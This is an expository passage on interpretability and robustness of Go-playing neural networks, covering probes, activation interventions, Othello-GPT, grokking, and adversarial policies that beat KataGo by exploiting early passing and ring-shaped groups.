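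The design of a network can also guarantee success on unfamiliar cases. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) reports that convolutional networks can handle test cases that share no features with the training data. One task was to tell sequences of the form ABB from those of the form ABA, whatever words filled the places. This worked because of a symmetry, since replacing one word with another leaves the pattern intact. Schraudolph and colleagues built a similar symmetry into their Go networks. Swapping all the colours automatically reversed every prediction, so passing a colour-swap test is no evidence of learning, as with van der Werf's rotated boards.

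### What can spoil the test

A test can miss memorisation if its positions are too close to the training data. AlphaGo's first value network had memorised the results of the human games it trained on, and its much larger error on new positions revealed this. Suppose its developers had instead held back a random tenth of the positions in every game. About 99 per cent of the test positions would have been one move away from a training position with the same result, since both neighbours of a position would be held back only about 1 per cent of the time. A network that remembered the games would have done well on that 99 per cent, and its memorisation could easily have gone unnoticed.

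The developers fixed the memorisation by taking each training position from a different game. A tester should likewise split the data by game. The tester should also give the lookup baseline all 16 versions of each board that come from rotating it, reflecting it and swapping the colours. Otherwise a network may beat the baseline only because it has effectively seen more boards.

Results against a single opponent can mislead in the same way. Schraudolph and colleagues trained one network against a weak program and another against itself. After about 2,000 games, both started to play worse against a third program because they had begun to fit the habits of their training opponents.

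A poor similarity measure can also make lookup seem easier to rule out than it is. Hamming distance is such a bad guide to territory that almost any trained network will beat a baseline that uses it. In psychology, Nosofsky and Johansen showed in *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization* that a model based only on similarity to examples can account for a wide variety of results that others had taken as signs of rules. The tester should therefore try several measures, including ones that allow for shifted walls or compare groups instead of points, and look for boards on which all of them give the wrong answer. A good score on such boards rules out lookup with those measures, but not lookup with a learned measure that already contains a notion of territory.

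Taylor and colleagues point out that a person or animal may answer a new question correctly by using a general representation formed during learning, or by combining several separate memories only when the question arises. The answer alone doesn't show which happened. Similarly, a Go network's behaviour can show how far its judgements extend beyond its training games, but not the form in which it stores them.

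Finally, search can hide what the network has learned. On the board with the filled eye, a program that looks one move ahead can detect the capture of Black's stones, even if its network had rated them safe. Schraudolph and colleagues faced this problem when comparing their network with a commercial program, The Many Faces of Go. They set that program to a low skill level, which essentially switched off its deep lookahead, and used only one move of lookahead with their own network. They considered this a fair test of how well each side evaluated a position.

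We can test a network such as KataGo's by reading its ownership map and policy before any search, then repeating the test with more and more visits. A correct answer before any search comes from the network alone. If the answer becomes correct only after a few hundred visits, it depends on the search, and the same network may fail on boards where the decisive capture is too many moves ahead for the search to find.

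## Looking inside a Go network for territory

To find out how a network reaches its answers, we have to look at its activations, the numbers its layers compute. In a convolutional Go network, these are grouped into channels, each with one number for every point of the board. We can therefore draw a channel as a picture and compare it with the position.

The most direct evidence of a learned notion of territory comes from a picture of a network's activations. In 2017, before KataGo, David Wu trained a smaller network in a project called GoNN. He trained it only to predict the next move in human games, and never gave it the winner, the score or the owner of any point. When he plotted its activations, he found a pattern that a Go player would readily recognise as predicted ownership.

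Such a pattern may well help predict moves, because people rarely play inside settled areas and take more risks when they are behind. The pattern also appeared just before a global pooling layer, which reduces each channel to a few numbers for the whole board, such as its average. Suppose a channel holds +1 for each of Black's points and −1 for each of White's. On the finished 5x5 board that Black won 15 to 10, its average is (15 − 10)/25, or 0.2. Multiplying by the 25 points gives the winning margin of 5, so a network that pools an ownership map has a score estimate even if nobody trained it on scores.

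This is good evidence that a network can learn something like territory without being taught it. But the match was judged by eye, and a cruder quantity, such as Zobrist's influence function, could look much the same on ordinary boards. Wu expects strong networks to compute something close to territory but adjusted for uncertainty. The picture also doesn't show whether the pattern affected the network's moves.

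### KataGo's ownership map

KataGo produces a much clearer map, but only because Wu trained it to. For each point l of the board, he added this penalty to the training objective, up to a constant weight:

−[(1 + o)/2 · log((1 + ô)/2) + (1 − o)/2 · log((1 − ô)/2)].

Here o is the point's final owner, +1 for the player to move and −1 for the opponent, and ô is the network's forecast. A forecast of 0.8 means a 90 per cent probability that the player to move will own the point. The penalty is then 0.11 if she does and 2.30 if she doesn't. Because each point is scored separately, a finished 19x19 game supplies 361 corrections, compared with one from the result.

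Wu measured the benefit in shorter training runs of about two days, with various parts removed. Without the ownership target and a similar target for the score, KataGo reached 1,139 Elo instead of 1,329, so the full version would win about three games in four against the reduced one. Reaching the same strength without the targets took roughly 1.65 times as much training. Wu removed the two targets together, so we don't know how much of the gain came from ownership.

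An early version of KataGo used the map to break ties, by discouraging moves in areas that one player almost certainly owned. KataGo doesn't otherwise use the map to choose moves, but the information behind it may still matter. KataGo computes the map and its forecast of the winner from the same small set of channels. For the map, it takes a weighted sum of the channels at each point and squashes the result into the range from −1 to 1. The forecast starts from three numbers per channel: its average over the board, the average times (b − 14)/10, and the average times ((b − 14)² − 10)/100, where b is the board's width. Adding these with weights of 206, 280 and 100 gives the average times b², which is the channel's total over a board of any size. The forecast could therefore easily use the sum of the map's values before squashing, but we can't tell from the wiring alone whether it does.

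KataGo also receives part of the answer as input. Its inputs mark stones with one, two or three liberties, groups that the opponent can capture in certain ways, and areas that Benson's algorithm proves safe. The network could produce a correct map of those areas by copying its input.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo's ownership map to measure how interconnected positions are. They added a stone at a random empty point and recorded how the ownership forecast changed around each group and in each contested area. They counted two places as linked if their forecasts regularly shifted together. By this measure, professionals have played more interconnected positions since AlphaGo, although the rise began around 2008. The map is clearly sensitive to single stones, but the researchers treat KataGo as an authority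 and do not compare the shifts with the correct owners. They also let KataGo search briefly before they read the map, so the results don't isolate the network.

### How a probe works

With a probe, we can measure what we would otherwise judge by eye. To look for territory in a network that wasn't trained to display it, we could proceed as follows.

1. Collect finished boards and label each one, using flood fill, according to whether Black owns a certain point.
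2. Feed the boards to the network without changing its weights, and record the activations z at one layer.
3. Fit a weight for each activation, and a constant c, so that the sum w·z + c is positive when Black owns the point and negative when she doesn't.
4. Measure how often this is right on boards from other games.
5. Repeat for the other layers, and compare the results with controls.

The probe has to be simple, because the stones on a finished board already determine who owns each point. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that a network cannot add information to its input and can only make it easier to read. A powerful enough probe could learn flood fill by itself and find territory in the raw board, but these four boards show that a linear probe, which only adds up weighted numbers, cannot.

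```
1            2            3            4
. B . B W    . B . B W    . B . B W    . B . B W
. B . . W    . . . B W    . B . B W    . . . . W
. B . B .    . B . B .    . B . B .    . B . B .
. B . . W    . . . B W    . . . . W    . B . B W
. B . B W    . B . B W    . B . B W    . B . B W
```

On boards 1 and 2, one of Black's two walls is complete, so Black owns the left-hand column. On boards 3 and 4, both walls have a gap, and a path of empty points leads from the left-hand column to a white stone. But boards 1 and 2 together contain the same stones on the same points as boards 3 and 4 together. Any weighted sum of stones therefore has the same total over both pairs, so it cannot be positive on both boards of one pair and negative on both boards of the other.

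If a linear probe classifies such boards correctly from the tenth layer, the layers below must have made territory easier to decode. This may not be a result of training, however. A network with random weights also turns the board into many new numbers, and a weighted sum of those may happen to follow territory. We therefore need to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw board. Probing for random labels is a further check, because a probe with thousands of weights may fit anything.

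### Go terms and chess concepts

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022), Tomlin, He and Klein took their labels from 458,182 comments that reviewers wrote on 9,524 games. They used probes to predict, from a network's activations for each position, whether the comment contained a certain Go term. They tested two networks. One learned from human games and played at a good amateur level, and the other, ELF OpenGo, learned from self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did.

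The table gives the probability that the probe assigns a higher score to a position whose comment contains the term than to one whose comment doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Term | Learned from human games | Learned from self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone near a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 |
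| Cut | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Up | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Go terms were easier to predict than ordinary control words, and easier from the network trained on human games than from an untrained copy. But the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than "eye". The probe presumably detects situations in which reviewers tend to use that word, and it could do the same for Go terms.

The labels are also noisy, since reviewers seldom mention an obvious eye. When Tomlin and colleagues instead used simple rules to detect eyes, walls, cuts and ladders on the board, the average scores rose to 0.96 and 0.98. The probes worked best on early layers for these patterns. That makes sense for a small enclosed space, but territory also requires judging whether the surrounding stones will live. A score for eyes doesn't measure whether a network does that.

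Chess allowed a more detailed study because programmers had already written formulas for many of its concepts. McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict the values of these formulas from AlphaZero's activations, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so the researchers penalised large weights to make each probe rely on only a few. One target was Stockfish 8's overall evaluation of a position. Stockfish 8 is a conventional chess program. Early in AlphaZero's training, the probes could hardly predict this evaluation. After 64,000 training steps, probes from the tenth layer onwards explained over 75 per cent of its variation.

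McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's errors were largest. In all 12 where the probe scored White higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula leaves out such captures because its search will find them, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to take them into account. A probe for territory might err in a similar way. If its output differed from flood fill's mostly in areas with dead stones, the network might be representing who will own each point rather than who owns it now.

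A low score can also mislead. The probes detected threats to pieces well in early layers but much less well in later ones, so someone who tested only the last layer might conclude that the network had no concept of a threat.

### When a network doesn't use what a probe can read

A probe finds a correlation. A channel that tracks the number of nearby black stones will usually agree with Black's territory in ordinary games, so a probe may score well by reading it. Even a channel that follows territory exactly may be a by-product of some other calculation and have no effect on the network's output.

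Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board, offers a better control and a way to test whether a program uses a concept. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed an AlphaZero-style program for nine patterns that players learn. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the player takes the other and connects the pieces.

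For their control, they shuffled the cells of every board with the same random rearrangement and trained another probe on the shuffled boards. The difference in accuracy between the two probes is called selectivity. Shuffling keeps all the information but destroys the connections between cells. It also preserves the Hamming distance between any two boards, so a player that looks up the most similar board would do equally well with or without the shuffle. The same control would suit territory, which depends just as much on adjacency.

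The probes had high selectivity, especially for patterns that could win the game immediately. Lovering and colleagues then built 100 boards for each pattern. On the boards for useful patterns, such as the bridge, the right replies would win the game and any others would lose it. By the end of training, the program could use all of the useful patterns. During training, its search passed the tests before the network alone did, which suggests that the network learned the patterns from the search.

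A program may pass both kinds of test and still not use its representation of the bridge to choose its replies. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether a failure to recognise a pattern leads to a mistake in play.

An intervention can show this connection. We run the network on two boards, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes as the concept predicts. For territory, we could use the pair from the previous section, in which one added black stone fills an eye and Black loses her group. If the copied activations represent whether the group lives and the network uses them, its outputs should change as if the eye had been filled. As a control, we would copy the same activations from the board with the harmless white stone, and the outputs should change very little.

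Interventions are also difficult, because we can't always change one fact about a position without changing another. In chess, as McGrath and colleagues explain, moving a queen out of danger may expose the king to check. If we edit the network's activations instead, we may create a combination that no real position produces, and the output may then be meaningless.

### Ladders in Leela Zero

Leela Zero is an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, without KataGo's extra inputs. In 2023 researchers used interventions to find out how it evaluates ladders. In a ladder, each attacking move leaves a group with one liberty. The defender extends the group to gain a second liberty, and the attacker takes it away. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures the group. But if another of the defender's stones already lies on the path, the group can connect to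 it and escape. This stone, the ladder breaker, may be many points away.

The researchers made 50 pairs of boards, with and without a breaker. Without one, the network gave the attacker's next ladder move a typical probability of 39.7 per cent, and with one, only 3.4 per cent. They then copied activations from the boards with a breaker into the runs without one, and measured

effect = (ℓ_copied − ℓ_without) / (ℓ_with − ℓ_without),

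where ℓ is the average logarithm of the move's probability. An effect of 0 means that the copied activations make no difference, and an effect of 1 means that they account for all of it.

Copying a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9 per cent, lowering the probability of the ladder move from 39.7 to about 5.6 per cent. This changed 1,805 of the about 3.7 million numbers in the network's main layers. The next most important channel had an effect of only 15.7 per cent. This is much better evidence than a probe could give, because the copying changed the network's preferred move in the predicted way.

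Channel 118 is not a general concept of a ladder, though. It responded almost identically when the researchers moved a stone so that there was no ladder, so other parts of the network must recognise the ladder itself. It also served only one of the four diagonal directions, and the others seem to have similar channels. The network judged ladders less well when they had already run for longer than usual, which rarely happens in real games. A person who follows the zigzag has none of these restrictions. When the researchers tried to trace how the network computes channel 118, they identified 154 important combinations of layer and channel, but these recovered only about 40 per cent of the channel's effect.

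The researchers did not test for territory, but two of their findings bear on it. Leela Zero stores information about whether to pass along the top edge of its internal grid, and some unrelated activity near the bottom leaks into that calculation. The researchers predicted from this that a certain artificial position would make passing more likely in one orientation than in the others. The probability was two to three times as high in that orientation, although rotating the board does not change who owns which points. The second finding is that, to forecast the winner, the network draws evidence for the player to move and evidence against her from two interlocking checkerboards of points. A simple final count would treat neighbouring points alike, so if the network adds up territory, it must do so in an earlier layer or in a less direct form.

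### Othello-GPT

The most thorough use of probes and interventions on a board game is in Othello, where players place discs on an 8x8 board and every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal moves. It received the names of the squares in order of play, but no picture of the board, and learned to continue the lists with moves that were almost always legal.

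When Li and colleagues removed all games with one of the four possible first moves from the training data, the model still made legal moves in those games, so memorised openings could not explain its legal play. They also trained probes to read the state of each square. A linear probe was wrong on about a fifth of squares, hardly better than on an untrained model, but a probe with one extra layer was wrong on only 1.7 per cent.

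Next they changed the activations until the probe's output for a chosen disc switched to the other colour, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. This would be hard to explain if the model did not use the representation the probe had found.

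The linear probe had failed because of its labels. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player to move or the opponent, instead of by colour, and a linear probe then recovered the board state with about 99 per cent accuracy. A Go network may likewise represent "my territory" rather than "Black's territory", so a tester who tries only one set of labels could miss the concept.

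Even if we can read and edit a model's internal board, the model might not use a general procedure to update it. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two co-authors argue that the model works out the board from many narrow rules. Many of its neurons respond to a particular move together with particular discs on nearby squares, and each contributes a little evidence about a few squares. On this reading, the model has no single rule for flipping lines across the whole board.

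The two findings are compatible, because the edits test how the model uses its internal board and the heuristics concern how it builds that board. But a collection of local rules may fail on positions that were rare in the training games, unlike a general rule for flipping lines, which works for any arrangement of discs. Leela Zero's separate channels for different ladder directions suggest that Go networks may also rely on collections of local rules.

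### What a model falls back on

Keyon Vafa and colleagues proposed a different test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They reason that a model that understands the board should use that understanding when it learns something new. They train an already trained model a little further on a few examples of a new task whose answers depend only on the state of the board, then examine how it extends those answers to other games. If the model relies on the board, it should give the same answer for two move sequences that reach the same position, and should be able to give different answers for different positions.

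The Othello models did this only weakly. They tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. That is enough to predict legal moves, their original task, but it leaves out much of the board. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in a model that accurately predicted planetary orbits. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formulas that best fitted them varied with the sample of solar systems.

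Othello-GPT seems to represent the full board, since Li's edits show that the board affects its moves, but it may still learn more easily from a shortcut. The test measures which representation a model tends to build on, so a model can fail it without lacking the concept. But the criterion of use also requires a model to use the concept on other tasks, and the test does show that a successful edit on one task doesn't guarantee this.

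We could train a Go network further on a few hundred boards to answer whether Black owns more corners than White. We would then test it on pairs of new boards where the corners have the same owners but the best moves differ, and on pairs where the best move is the same but the owners differ. A network that builds on territory should group the boards by owner, while one that has mostly learned which move to play may group them by move.

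### A network decoded in full

Researchers have worked out nearly everything a network does for one small task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got those pairs right but failed on the rest, as a lookup table would. After thousands more rounds of training on the same pairs, it got almost all the others right too.

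It had learned to turn numbers into angles. To add a and b, it does the following for each of five values of k, with w = 2πk/113:

1. It represents the numbers by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines these using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)).

It then adds the five results for each c and favours the answer with the highest total. For the right answer, every cosine is 1. If the five cosines have equal weight, the right answer's total is 5, while the total for an answer that is off by one is about −2 because the five angles differ.

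Interventions supported this account. Removing the five frequencies from the network's calculations ruined its performance, while removing the others did no harm. The researchers also tracked the algorithm during training and found that it began to form long before the network did well on new pairs, while the network still relied heavily on memorised answers. Training steadily pushed the weights to be small, which gradually removed the memorised answers, and the error on new pairs collapsed only after that.

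So a single network can shift from looking up memorized answers to using an algorithm, and for a long time it contains both. A Go network might keep both permanently, with general methods for common positions and narrow rules for others, because training on new games keeps reinforcing the narrow rules that help. Nobody has decoded a Go network well enough to know. Modular addition has a short exact solution and only 12,769 cases, while Leela Zero has 47 million weights, and researchers have not fully explained even its ladder channel.

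## Searching for positions where the notion breaks down

A program can search for positions that a Go network gets wrong. This can reveal mistakes that a tester designing boards by hand hasn't thought of, or that a probe misses because it was trained to detect a different concept. Such searches have found that the strongest Go programs make mistakes a beginner would avoid. Some of these mistakes follow a clear enough pattern to suggest what the network computes instead of the exact concept.

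### Pointless stones in settled territory

The simplest search takes a position from an ordinary game and adds stones that should make no difference, like the harmless white stone on one of the 5x5 boards. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, adding one stone or one of each colour, always inside a player's territory. They checked the results using KataGo with 800 visits. The program under test failed on a board if KataGo's estimate of the winning chances stayed within 10 percentage points of the original, but the program switched from a good move to one that cut its chances by at least 50 points. Since KataGo might make the same mistake, they gave it the right move from the original board as a hint.

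Without search, KataGo's network failed somewhere in 70 per cent of the games with one added stone and in 92 per cent with two. With 50 visits of search, it failed in 21 per cent with one stone and 68 per cent with two, in a set of 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. (The abstract gives 58 per cent, but the detailed results give that figure for misjudging who will win.) A game counts as a failure once a single mistake is found among some 600,000 boards, so these mistakes may be very rare.

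Three amateur players checked 100 of the boards and quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless on 90 of them. They could also tell that the program's new move was wrong in every case when the program played without search, and in 70 per cent of the cases when it played with search.

This is a failure of invariance, but the board position may explain only part of it. KataGo's network also receives the last few moves as input, and Lan and colleagues found that it relied heavily on the last one. When they averaged the network's policies for the same board with two different last moves, the failure rate for one added stone fell from 84 to 58 per cent on the 19 games. Tony Wang and colleagues object in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the added stones are unrealistic because they make it look as if KataGo had itself just chosen a poor move.

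### Training an opponent

Lan and colleagues could find bad positions but could not steer a game towards them. Wang and colleagues managed this by training a second network, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo.

1. The attacker starts as a small network of random numbers and plays a long series of games against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. It learns only from its own turns in those games, since the aim is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
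3. When it looks ahead, it chooses its own moves with the usual search formula but takes KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy.
4. It first faces an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version, and eventually to the final version with more and more visits.

The third step directs the attacker towards KataGo's mistakes. An ordinary search assumes a strong reply from the opponent, so it rejects any move that a good player could easily punish. The attacker keeps such a move if KataGo's network doesn't punish it. To do this, the attacker needs KataGo's outputs but not its weights, and it can make only legal moves.

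A long training run of this kind might produce a better Go player. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues also looked for a weak player who could beat the attacker. If the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the attacker, then the attacker must be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo.

### Passing too early

Training the first attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Without search, KataGo is about as strong as a weak professional. In a typical game, the attacker enclosed one corner and left stones scattered over KataGo's part of the board. KataGo then passed and the attacker passed as well, ending the game.

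This is the same problem as the stray stone on the first 5x5 board, on a larger scale. Because of the scattered stones, much of KataGo's territory didn't count under the Tromp-Taylor rules, while the attacker kept its corner. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games. After its last move, its network predicted an average win of 134.5 points, although it was one move away from losing by about 86.

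Lan and colleagues object that this is not a real defeat, because players normally capture the dead stones before applying the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo trained under several sets of rules and receives the current rules as an input. The rules used in these games were at least as common in its training as any others, and the options that make KataGo pass in a more human way were turned off.

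Both points seem right, and together they suggest that KataGo lacked something narrower than a notion of territory. It would have won if the dead stones had been removed, so the network was probably right about who controlled most areas. It could forecast who would own the points after further play, but not how the rules would score the board if the game stopped there.

Wang and colleagues suspect these games were too unlike KataGo's games against itself. The attacker's network is much smaller but had played many such games, and its typical error in forecasting the final score was less than 2 points, compared with over 220 for KataGo.

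A little search solves the problem, because a search that tries two passes in a row reaches the end of the game and gets the true result. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the attacker won only 15 per cent of its games. An attacker that simulated KataGo's search exactly won 88 per cent at 8 visits, but only 8 per cent at 16 and none at 32 or more.

Wang and colleagues also tried a direct repair by barring KataGo from passing as long as it had a legal move outside the territory that it could prove safe. The attacker then lost every game. But the ban created a new weakness in seki, a standoff where whoever moves first loses stones, so a player often does best to pass. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the modified version had to move, lost its stones and lost by 25.5.

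### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against the modified KataGo. This one wins by capturing a cyclic group, a large group whose stones form a closed ring around other stones. Here is a simplified example on a 9x9 board, with KataGo as Black:

```
. . . . . . . . .
. W W W . W W W .
. W B B B B B W .
. W B W W W B W .
. W B W . W B W .
. W B W W W B W .
. W B B B B B W .
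. W W W W W W W .
. . . . . . . . .
```

The black ring has one liberty left, and so do the eight white stones inside it. If it is Black's turn, she can play in the centre, capture the eight stones and save the ring. If it is White's turn, she can fill the gap at the top and capture all 16 stones of the ring.

In a real game the trap takes much longer to build. Wang and colleagues describe a game in which the attacker started a small group on move 20 that looked dead by normal standards. From move 74 on, the attacker gradually surrounded the ring of black stones that had enclosed this group. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

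Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human from about 128 visits. With 4,096 visits, it lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games to this attacker. It lost 82 per cent of 50 games with a million visits and 72 per cent of 50 games with ten million, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo, far more than the passing attack required.

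Yet the attacker is a weak player. *Human games* records that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. After more than 2,300 games on a public server, the attacker ranked at around 17 kyu, the rank that Indigo had on a Go server in 2005.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without any further training, the same attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are notable because the best human players almost never beat either program at such settings, and the attacker was choosing its moves as if it were playing KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they were set to 100,000 visits, and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on a public server. In the remaining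 game he captured the ring but was still behind on points.

More search helped KataGo correct such mistakes, but not reliably. Pelrine's team chose ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

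### A hypothesis about counting liberties

Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested why rings cause trouble. Each convolutional layer carries information only one point, so the network may count a long group's liberties by passing partial counts from stone to stone. If a count of three arrives from the east at a stone with one liberty of its own, the network would pass a count of four to the west. It would do the same in every direction along the group.

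To see how this could go wrong, take a line of four stones, each with one liberty that it shares with no other stone. Let r_t(i) be the count that has reached stone i from the left after t steps, and ℓ(i) the number of liberties next to stone i. Then

r_(t+1)(i) = r_t(i − 1) + ℓ(i − 1),

and the count that reaches stone 1 is always 0, because there is nothing to its left.

| Steps | Stone 1 | Stone 2 | Stone 3 | Stone 4 |
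|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After the third step the counts stop changing. The counts from the right mirror these, so each stone receives a total of three from its two sides. Adding its own liberty gives the correct count of four.

In a simplified ring of 12 stones, again with one liberty each, every stone has a left neighbour, so every step adds 1 to every count and the counting never stops. After 30 steps, each stone has received 30 from each side. With its own liberty that makes 61, although the group has only 12 liberties. A network that relied on this total would rate the ring as extremely safe. Flood fill avoids the error by marking the points it has already visited, but the network would need extra channels to keep such a record and a more complicated method to use it.

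The simple method works in most games. The small ring around a one-point eye should cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and the training games contain an enormous number of such rings. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training did little to favor a better method.

This is a hypothesis, and nobody has found such counts inside KataGo. Wu is more than 70 per cent confident that it is broadly right, or at least that convolution and the rarity of rings are the main causes. His best evidence is that KataGo's misjudgement disappeared when he edited the board so that the ring no longer linked back to itself but the stones inside remained surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or between the ring and the stones inside.

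Wang and colleagues edited boards even more carefully. In one pair, they swapped the colours of two neighbouring stones, which broke the ring without changing the score, any group's liberties, which groups would live or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards completely differently. A few channels in layer 26 of the network had very different activations for whole and broken rings, but not for two boards on which the ring was already broken. The researchers did not test whether changing those channels would change the evaluation. A similar intervention could test Wu's hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, blocking the relayed count at one stone of a ring should make the network rate the ring as less safe.

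Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond rings. Partway through training, the attacker was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won by capturing large groups that were running out of liberties, most of which were not rings. KataGo often filled one of a group's last two liberties itself to keep the group connected. The attacker's method failed against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and it began to win those games consistently only after it learned to build rings that took longer to capture.

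### Three attempts at repair

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Wu had already started on the first in December 2022, when he hand-picked positions with rings and had 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games start from them. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. Within five months, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo limited to just 32 visits.

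For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo. In KataGo's training, 18 per cent of the games were against an attacker. The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which uses attention to link distant points. They trained it from scratch on its own games, and it reached roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

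They then trained new attackers against each defended network. The table also includes an earlier result from Wang and colleagues for the May 2023 network.

| Network under attack | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | original attacker, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| | | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring with a new inside shape | 4,096 | 65% |
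| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring among many capturable stones | 512 | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, after passing in the opening | 512 | 91.5% |
| | | 4,096 | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

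Each attacker had a different amount of training, so we cannot use the percentages to rank the defences. The results include no KataGo network newer than May 2024, so we cannot use them to judge how KataGo performs in 2026.

All but one of these attacks use a ring. To a person the rings look much alike and are about equally easy to handle, but each was new enough to beat a network that had practised on others. *Iterated adversarial training*, a commentary on the games against the network from the second defence, describes one attacker that leads KataGo to link its stones in pairs with two-point gaps. The attacker then threatens to cut the links one after another. KataGo fills the gaps to stay connected, uses up its liberties and loses the whole ring.

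In the gift attack, KataGo adds a stone beside one of its own where the attacker can capture both. Normally KataGo could then capture one stone back, but the ban on repeating positions prevents it. The attacker uses the extra move to make a second eye, which brings a dead group back to life. In a game that *Positional adversarial training* follows move by move, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances had reached 98 per cent by move 24. KataGo gave away two stones on move 344 and again on move 366, and lost by 10.5 points.

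KataGo's network receives the currently forbidden moves as an input, but when KataGo makes the gift, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away. Even if the recapture were allowed, the gift would gain KataGo nothing. Miscounting around a ring therefore cannot explain all of KataGo's strange mistakes. This mistake seems easier to fix with search, though. The gift attack does much worse than the ring attack at high visit counts, and Pelrine could reproduce it only against KataGo with a single visit.

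The transformer's failure is evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that blames convolution. Before anyone had run the test, he wrote that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. A transformer doesn't have to relay counts from neighbour to neighbour, yet this one lost 2.5 per cent of its games at 512 visits even to the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo. It may have learned another way of counting that fails on rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training process is responsible, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions. A much deeper transformer might do better.

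### What the failures say about KataGo's concepts

KataGo may have no concept of liberties or living groups and only recognise arrangements like those in its training games. If so, retraining should protect it against the rings it was trained on and very little else. Alternatively, it may have an approximate concept, an internal quantity that matches the true one on ordinary boards but not on rare ones. Its mistakes should then depend on a specific feature, such as a closed ring, and retraining might correct the common cases without changing the underlying method. A third possibility is that KataGo could learn the exact concept but has trained on too few rings. With enough training it should then handle rings in general, much as the small network for modular addition eventually gave correct answers for pairs outside its training set, and attackers would have to look for a different kind of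 weakness.

The edited boards count against the first interpretation. Swapping two stones hardly changes how much a board resembles the training games by any simple measure, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically when the swap broke the ring. We would expect this from a calculation that works on most groups and fails on rings.

The retraining results are less clear-cut. In the online discussion where Wu set out his hypothesis, another participant imagined a network that could never recognise rings in general. It would learn to avoid them in one corner, then lose to them in the next, and forget the first lesson while learning the second. The final network in the second defence did keep what it had learned, since with enough search it beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but it had not learned a rule that covered the next variation.

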